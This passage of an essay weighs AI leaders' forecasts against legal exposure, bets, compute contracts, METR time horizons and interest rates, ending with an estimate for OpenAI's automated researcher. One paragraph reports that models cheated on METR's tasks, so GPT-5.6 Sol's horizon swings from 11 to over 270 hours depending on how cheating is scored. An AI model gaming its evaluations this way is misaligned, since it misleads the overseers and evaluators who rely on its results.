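Even forecasts in the prospectus carry limited legal risk. Courts usually protect predictions that come with specific warnings, including predictions in an initial offering. Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen below what the buyer paid, so the company owes nothing for a failed forecast if the price holds up. Buyers must sue within three years of the offering. For Anthropic, that period ends in November 2029, so a dishonest forecast about 2028 could still get the company into trouble, but one about 2035 probably couldn't.

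In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court decided how Section 11 applies to statements of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares argued that this made the stated belief untrue. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, if the statement includes a false claim of fact, or if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that would make a reasonable investor read the statement differently.

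Suppose a company wrote in its prospectus, "We believe AI will do most office work by 2028." Under *Omnicare*, that belief could prove wrong without breaking the law. But the company could be liable if its executives privately expected 2040, or if their own forecasters had told them 2040 and they didn't disclose it. It wouldn't have to mention every doubter. The Court gave the example of a single junior lawyer who disagreed with six senior colleagues. Like the founder's $30 million promise, the ruling therefore deters insincere forecasts but not honest optimism.

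### Lying about a product and being wrong about the future

American authorities have punished false claims about what AI already does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misdescribed their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders.

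That April, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors said that AI completed effectively none of them and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work by hand. If Saniger had said that his app would run itself within two years, and believed it, he could have been just as wrong about the technology without committing fraud.

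This distinction mattered when Tesla shareholders sued over Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their case in the autumn of 2024. She found that the safe harbour protected promises about the future, and that the shareholders hadn't adequately alleged that the other statements were false or that Musk had known it. Other shareholders sued in August 2025, after the robotaxi service in Austin had early problems. The dismissal shows that a chief executive can miss dates for years, on a product his own engineers are building, with few legal consequences, but it doesn't show that Musk's forecasts were reasonable.

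A claim about the present can also make a forecast seem more credible. In October 2016, the month Musk promised the drive across the country, Tesla released a video with the caption "The car is driving itself." A Tesla engineer later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance, and that the video showed what the company might be able to build, not what customers could buy. Separating the two kinds of claim is useful because a court is more likely to examine the one about the present. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an AI research intern, it took a greater legal risk than Altman had with his forecast a year earlier, although OpenAI's loose definition of an intern reduced that risk.

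### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lets readers compare what the company's leaders wrote under Section 11 liability with what they write freely. The best comparison is with Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought there was a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. He also wrote that AI might be only one to two years from building its own successor without help.

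In the prospectus, Anthropic is at least as enthusiastic about AI's effects but vaguer about their timing. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's belief that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than electricity or the internet. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes its hope that AI could cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warnings alongside Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

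| Subject | Essays and interviews | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Amodei: powerful AI possibly in one to two years, very probably in the next few | AI will "rapidly" transform the economy |
| AI that improves AI | Amodei: may build its successor unaided in one to two years. Clark: at least a 60% chance by the end of 2028 | Claude models "increasingly perform our research"; a large acceleration may come "imminently" |
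| Danger | Amodei: 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", with no probability |

None of the passages about progress that Turner and ABC News quote gives a year for powerful AI. The closest thing to a date is "imminently", a word Anthropic added in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as writing that its estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which is roughly two years of progress in one year.

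The amendment also changed a warning. In the October version, quoted in Carpenter's hostile commentary *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its work "until after it has occurred". A week later it added that this had already happened, according to *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. It also wrote that no existing model had crossed the line and that it was still assessing the data.

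These changes are more informative than the general enthusiasm, because somebody at Anthropic decided that the October wording was no longer enough. Still, "may imminently" is a weak commitment. Investors can hardly complain about an unnecessary warning if the acceleration never comes, but they might well have had a case if it had already come and Anthropic had called it merely possible, because American courts have allowed suits against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had materialised. A careful lawyer would therefore want the sentence in the prospectus even if the chance of acceleration were only one in five. 凤凰网 also reports the sceptics' reply that a prospectus advertises the company, and investors may be pleased to hear that its AI is about to speed up its own development.

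The prospectus and the essays also treat self-improving AI differently. In January Amodei included the feedback loop in his case for taking the dangers seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that "closing the loop" is now the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only one would get an incomplete idea of what the company intends.

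### Lawyers have a bias too

The lawyers who draft a prospectus try to prevent lawsuits, and giving investors the company's best guess isn't always the best way to do that. The prospectus is therefore not necessarily the honest version of what Amodei says elsewhere.

Companies have good reason to list too many dangers in their filings. About a third of Anthropic's filing is risk factors, the section that lists what could go wrong. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had already tried drafting such a section for an AI company, starting with "no guarantee that the company's products will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". A warning like that protects the company whether the chance is 20% or one in a billion, so including it reveals almost nothing about the probability.

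Lawyers also have reason to remove opinions. The prospectus's main passage on extinction begins "Concerns have been raised", and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic mentions the subject only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence is true as long as somebody has raised concerns, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to any view of how serious the danger is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes the company's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". He also observes that the filing presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic, mentions people relying too much on AI only once, and never mentions people losing their skills.

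Lawyers would want to remove "2027" from the prospectus whether Amodei still expected powerful AI that year or had given up on it, so its absence is almost no evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The words "we believe" are slightly more informative, because they would have exposed Anthropic's leaders to liability under *Omnicare* if those leaders had privately stopped expecting AI to transform the economy. The prospectus is therefore modest evidence that they are sincere about the general direction of AI.

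### Giving up shares

Daniel Kokotajlo risked his own money when he left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company. By his account, the shares he could have lost made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped the threat to take them after Vox made the terms public that May, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

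His refusal is strong evidence that he wasn't warning people about AI for the money. It is much weaker evidence for his dates, because the shares would probably be worth most if AI advanced as quickly as he predicted. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion early in 2024 and $852 billion two years later. As a signal of fast progress, the refusal fails the test at the start of this section, because it would cost him more if his forecast were right than if it were wrong. Refusing could still make sense if he thought money would soon matter very little. But a person who expected AGI in 2050 and cared about being free to speak might have refused too.

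Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before the company went public. This may have been a similar sacrifice, but employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned, so we can't tell from the timing alone what he gave up. Other employees have taken smaller risks. More than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories' shares might lose value if companies acted on the letter, but each signature made that only slightly more likely.

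### Bets offered, refused and accepted

In May 2022 Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. The AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 against AGI arriving by then, and proposed five tests to settle it. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. After Musk forecast in April 2024 that AI would become smarter than any one person, Marcus offered to bet $1 million, and an investor offered to raise it to $10 million. Musk didn't accept that bet, which he would have lost.

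Musk's failure to accept the bet is only weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. He may have thought he would lose, wanted to deny a critic publicity, or never seen the offer. He was also worth roughly $200 billion at the time, so $1 million meant about as much to him as $1 does to someone with $200,000. Accepting would therefore have shown little about his confidence either. Marcus had far more to lose in proportion to his wealth, though making an offer is less risky if the person making it doubts that anyone will accept.

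Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI, accepted a different bet from Marcus in December 2024. They listed ten difficult tasks, including writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. On average, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is 10 in 11, or 91%. Accepting these odds is much stronger evidence of his confidence than accepting even odds would be. But he may also have thought a public test was worth paying for, in which case he could be less than 91% confident.

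Another problem with bets on AGI is that a person who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect their winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around at the start of 2030. Those terms amount to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, which somebody who merely wanted a loan might accept. The bet would be a better guide to Yudkowsky's beliefs if he had to repay $2,000.

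### Buying computing power in advance

Companies make far larger bets when they order computing power. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. Google was to receive about $121 billion of this. The October filing listed about $110 billion for Amazon and about $45 billion for Microsoft, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash.

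These contracts pass the test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage quickly. If AI disappoints, the company will still owe the money, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on its other agreements. Shareholders, including the founders, would lose first, and lenders and suppliers would bear part of the loss if Anthropic went bankrupt.

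But the contracts support a less dramatic claim than powerful AI by 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. In the first half of the year, it spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If it pays the $895 billion evenly over a fixed period, the revenue it needs to keep that share the same is easy to work out:

| Period of payment | Cost per year | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of current revenue |
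|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $45 billion | $93 billion | 1.4 |
| 10 years | $90 billion | $187 billion | 2.8 |

Rijo describes the spending as spread over about two decades, though the payments probably won't be even. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, so even the second row requires only about three more quarters of growth at that rate. A company could sensibly sign these contracts if it expected AI to be a very popular office tool and thought the "country of geniuses" was fantasy.

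Anthropic could also sign these contracts because it is short of computing power today. It admits that it underestimated its needs in the past. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead, and this helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million. Competition is another reason to sign, since a company that waits for proof of demand may find that its rivals have taken the chips. Some suppliers also invest in Anthropic, so part of the money they put in comes back to them as sales.

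The computing power that Amodei refuses to buy may be more revealing. Early in 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption that its revenue would soon reach a trillion dollars, and the growth came even a year late. He explained that customers take time to adopt new technology, so revenue could lag well behind the arrival of powerful AI. That argument is reasonable, but it means his spending tests his forecast of revenue and hardly tests his forecast of powerful AI.

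Announcing future spending binds a company less than signing a contract does. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. By February 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, according to CNBC, which is closer to $120 billion a year. A reader who had treated the first total as proof of OpenAI's confidence would have had to partly revise that judgment within three months.

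### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

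Anthropic's shareholders, including Amodei, bear the cost. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, for example, releasing it six weeks late would lose the company nearly $800 million in revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales. Customers might also leave for a rival that released a better model first.

The delay and Kokotajlo's shares have the same flaw as evidence that AI is advancing quickly. A six-week delay hurts a company more when progress is fast, because rivals can pull further ahead in that time. The delay is better evidence that Amodei believes in the danger. He gave up sales in return for good publicity and a safer model, and the safer model is worth something to him only if he thinks the risks are real.

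The publicity may have helped Anthropic, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the laws that Amodei proposed in the same essay, including outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that has just slowed down voluntarily is in a better position to ask the government to slow its competitors. The delay may also have freed chips for paying customers while Anthropic was renting extra capacity at high prices. Amodei announced the delay after the share sale, so the announcement couldn't reduce what investors paid.

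Some forecasters think far more than six weeks is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. The six-week delay is not evidence that Amodei thinks the danger is as hard to remove as Lifland does. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points to another sacrifice by Anthropic, which is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety. That may be harder to reverse than the delay.

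A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it was understating to prospective investors how much it was willing to give up for safety. The delay suggests that he was wrong about the first point and right about the second.

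## Checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the speaker

A sacrifice such as Anthropic's six-week delay can show that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. A reader who can judge the evidence directly has less need to know what the speaker believes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has explained why in terms of probability.

He imagines a path beside a garden sprinkler. At night the sprinkler runs 10% of the time, and when it is running, the path has a 90% chance of being slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery path at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the path only through the sprinkler.

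Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tends to be good evidence for it, and experts who see that evidence come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good evidence exists. But a listener who has already examined and understood all of that evidence has almost nothing left to learn from the belief, or from the expert's job, honesty or shares:

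P(claim is true, given the evidence and the expert's opinion) = P(claim is true, given the evidence)

Outsiders can rarely examine all the evidence behind a claim. In Amodei's argument from the scaling laws, a reader can check the published record of models improving with more computing power, but nobody can yet check how much more improvement it would take to outdo Nobel Prize winners at research. Speakers also tend to present only part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging one step in an argument can take decades of experience.

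Testimony therefore still adds something when the speaker has seen evidence that the listener can't, or can judge the evidence better. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors.

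Readers have to trust METR for much of the assessment. METR is more credible here than Anthropic would be because it doesn't sell AI and because, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. But METR adds that much of the evidence readers can't see had several plausible interpretations, so even people with full access had to use judgement.

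### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of AI progress that outsiders can check. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives an AI six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

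A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

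METR can test a public model without its maker's help, but it needs the maker's permission to test one before release. It doesn't manage to test every notable model.

The measure has become least reliable for the best models. METR warns that its existing tasks can't measure reliably above 16 hours, the level Mythos Preview reached. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) introduced its current tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

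How evaluators count cheating can matter more than any of this. According to Metavert, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the growth rate is still hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so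 raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The trend of 2025 and the results of 2026

In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically. It was unclear whether the faster pace would last. That November, in his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast, he projected the trend to the end of 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls making a bolder guess in January, with a median time horizon of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

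| | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's projection for the end of 2026 | 16 hours | 3 hours |
| Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | – |
| Best result on METR's tasks, February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Best result on METR's tasks, April to May 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours |
| OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks, autumn 2026 | A little over 2 hours | About 12 minutes |

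AI had reached both of Greenblatt's figures by May. Cotra, who has since joined METR, decided by March that her guess was much too conservative, although the 95% confidence interval for the February result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anyone who had extended the faster trend of 2025 would have forecast more accurately than most experts.

The bottom row of the table comes from work inside OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Those rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The 80% figure comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates that the best AI in September would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which he puts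 at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That makes OpenAI's figure about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

Part of this gap may not be real. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from other tests because METR had no direct measurement. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The gap at 50% success, which impossible tasks affect less, is roughly eightfold.

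An eightfold gap is still large. A good explanation is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas real research depends on context and taste. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's attempt to deal with this difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

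### Indexes, experiments, revenue and government tests

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra currently have the highest scores. Epoch can test public models without the companies' cooperation, but a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

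The index also shows how much an estimate can depend on data from the companies. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Mythos but otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models gives an estimate that progress has become about 1.9 times as fast, but outsiders can't rerun the tests on those models.

Experiments can measure how much AI speeds up work without relying on secret data or people's impressions of their own speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single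 task, whose success a computer can measure. Both groups used AI, so the 1.8 does not measure the gain over working without it.

Revenue measures whether customers find AI worth paying for. Epoch tracks it, and its latest figures include Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Outsiders depend on the companies for these numbers, but Anthropic now reports its revenue under securities law, so inventing a figure would carry legal risk. Lifland and colleagues have started using revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding. Revenue can make AI look more or less capable than it is, because a company can earn a lot from a good office assistant, and could keep an excellent automated researcher for its own use and sell nothing.

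Governments also test models. Sarma and colleagues include Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in their list of testing bodies. Both institutes concentrate on dangerous abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. In December 2025 the British institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth early in 2024. The institutes have no products to sell, but they need companies' agreement to test unreleased models. Skill at hacking also doesn't show that a model is close to being able to run a research programme.

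### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong about the future, so market prices are another possible check. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today. If investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money.

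A standard formula from economics makes this more exact. In a simple version, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

real rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × growth rate

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. Suppose that impatience is negligible, θ is 1 and the economy grows by 2% a year. The real rate is then 2%. If AI raised growth to 12%, the rate would be 12%. If growth stayed at 2% but AI brought a 10% chance of extinction each year, the rate would also be 12%.

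If investors were certain that this change would come in five years, a ten-year bond would have to yield about 7%, the average of five years at 2% and five at 12%. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2% in 2025, so investors were clearly not certain. They could still have thought the change 10% likely, because that would raise the yield by only half a percentage point, and government borrowing or a shift in central bank policy can easily move yields by that much.

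Interest rates are valuable evidence because no AI company controls them. But most bond traders may never have thought seriously about AGI, and a trader who expects extinction has little to gain from a bet that pays off just before it. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down.

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. This doesn't really conflict with the evidence from the bond market, because shares can be worth that much if AI is merely a very profitable product. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a set of informed bets by people with something to lose, but bets on AI companies also partly reflect what the founders told investors.

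### When several sources are really one

When several people repeat the same source, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an AI company has an internal report on whether it will reach some milestone by a stated date. The report has a 70% chance of predicting success if the company will succeed, and a 20% chance if it won't, so a prediction of success has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Staff who have read the report repeat its conclusion 90% of the time and say the opposite 10% of the time. A reader who initially gives the company a 20% chance of success then hears from some of them.

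| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | Belief moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| One insider says "soon" | 2.5 | 39% |
| Three insiders say "soon", handled correctly | 3.5 | 47% |
| Three insiders say "soon", with their ratios multiplied | 16 | 80% |

The second and third insiders help a little, because they make it less likely that the first misstated the report. But even a thousand insiders could not raise the ratio above 3.5, because at best they can establish what the report concluded, and the report may be wrong.

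Something similar happened in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of the assessment. Cotra read it along with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Benjamin Todd extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Most of the evidence for these conclusions came from inside Anthropic, so they are less independent than they might seem to a reader who saw them all in one week.

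The AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward in April, mainly because of new results and faster doubling times from METR. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This agreement strengthens the signal only to the extent that the people behind those sources weren't reacting to the same product launches and the same METR chart.

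To avoid double counting, a reader can trace each opinion to its evidence and give each body of evidence one likelihood ratio, however many people cite it. When sources partly overlap, the right combined ratio usually lies between the strongest single ratio and the product of them all. Evidence from an independent source deserves more weight, especially if it could have contradicted the rest. For example, OpenAI's record of how often its agents finish a task does not depend on Anthropic's data, and it gives a less dramatic picture.

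### An automated AI researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's next research goal is a good test case for these checks because its date is precise and still in the future. The company announced it on a livestream in late October 2025, along with the goal of building an AI research intern.

The wording varies. In The Information's account, Jakub Pachocki spoke of systems that could do more advanced AI research by March 2028. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes a "legitimate AI researcher" that can handle entire projects by itself. OpenAI now says it will work "under human supervision", and Fortune adds that it could set its own research questions. A version that outsiders could check might go like this:

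- OpenAI gives its AI 50 broad research problems, each of which would take a skilled researcher about three months.
- The AI chooses the questions, designs and runs the experiments and writes up the results. People may watch and stop it, but they don't supply ideas or repair its work.
- Outside researchers compare the results with those of OpenAI's own staff on the same problems, without knowing which are which, and judge at least half of the AI's to be as good.
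- The AI passes by 31 March 2028.

By OpenAI's own figures, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed without help rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. These trends are easier to extend as odds (successes divided by failures), because odds have no upper limit. The odds rose by about 20% a month on the longer tasks and 16% on the shorter ones.

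In October, each doubling of a task's length divided the odds of success by about 1.6. Three months of work is roughly 500 hours, about six and a half doublings beyond a typical task of four to eight hours. If that rate holds for every doubling, today's agents would succeed at about 3% of three-month projects. With the odds growing by 20% a month, the success rate would reach 50% in about 20 months, or June 2028. The less favourable assumptions in the table are that the odds grow by 16% a month and that each doubling of length halves them, as in OpenAI's March figures.

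| Trend | Assumption | AI succeeds at half of three-month projects by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons, from 16 hours in April 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | December 2027 |
| METR's time horizons, from 16 hours in April 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | March 2029 |
| OpenAI's own tasks | Faster growth, smaller penalty for length | June 2028 |
| OpenAI's own tasks | Slower growth, larger penalty for length | August 2029 |

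These dates are rough. The calculation from OpenAI's figures extrapolates from tasks of a few hours to projects nearly a hundred times as long. The success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, and they vary a lot by type of work. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Choosing a good research question is probably even harder, and people at OpenAI still do that. The figures could understate progress, though, if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

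Other forecasters mostly give earlier dates, though for milestones that differ from this one.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Todd, November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's internal data |
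| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds a better version of itself unaided | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Trends in AI, seen from inside Anthropic |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 | Time horizons and his own trials |

The first three forecasts depend largely on what is happening at Anthropic, so they should count as little more than one. They may also be a poor guide to OpenAI if Anthropic is well ahead. Greenblatt's is the most independent of the four but is out of date. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so he may well have changed his estimate since METR's assessment came out.

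The last step is to allow for delays. Todd found that what AI company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as promised. In October 2025, OpenAI gave itself 29 months.

| Delay ratio | Months from October 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | March 2028 |
| 1.5 | 43.5 | Mid-2029 |
| 2 | 58 | August 2030 |
| 3 | 87 | January 2033 |

Ratios from six-month promises may not apply to a 29-month goal. The leaders in Todd's review were at most about a year late. If delays on longer projects are also about a year, rather than growing in proportion, the latest date is March 2029, not January 2033. *AI 2027* gives some support for this, since it looks further ahead and its ratio has so far been only about 1.1 to 1.5, depending on the measurement date. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at the 65% pace measured in February, the scenario's final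 stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

There are also reasons to expect a longer delay. A company that promises something within six months has usually seen most of it working, whereas nobody has yet built an AI that reliably chooses good research questions. Musk's robotaxis show how long the unsolved part of a problem can take. But if AI keeps speeding up AI research, the last year of work might take only a few months, and the ratio could fall below 1.

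A reasonable 80% range for the checkable version of the claim is October 2027 to January 2033, with even odds by about the middle of 2029 and perhaps a one-in-five chance by March 2028. The trends and the other forecasts alone would justify putting even odds somewhat earlier, but AI's weakness at judgement and the record of missed deadlines favour a later date. The chance that OpenAI *announces* an automated researcher by March 2028 is considerably higher, because OpenAI will decide what counts as one.

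Several observations should move the estimate well before then:

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided before September 2027, when the faster trend would get there | Earlier |
| That share is still below half in the summer of 2027 | Later, probably by a year or more |
| METR's staff start using evaluations that AI designed | Earlier, because this requires judgement |
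| New models keep topping Epoch's index but still fall short of its standard for employees | Later |
| Outside researchers find that AI does more than half of the research at a leading company, a threshold Sarma and colleagues suggest for rethinking long timelines | Much earlier |
| OpenAI publishes a test for its automated researcher and names an outside judge | No change to the date, but its announcement would deserve far more trust |

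A deliberate slowdown would also make the date later without showing that the technology was harder than expected. Restrictions on a single model might not delay the date much. In August 2026 OpenAI moved work on its Astra models into more secure systems, and the computing power used for training experiments on them fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.
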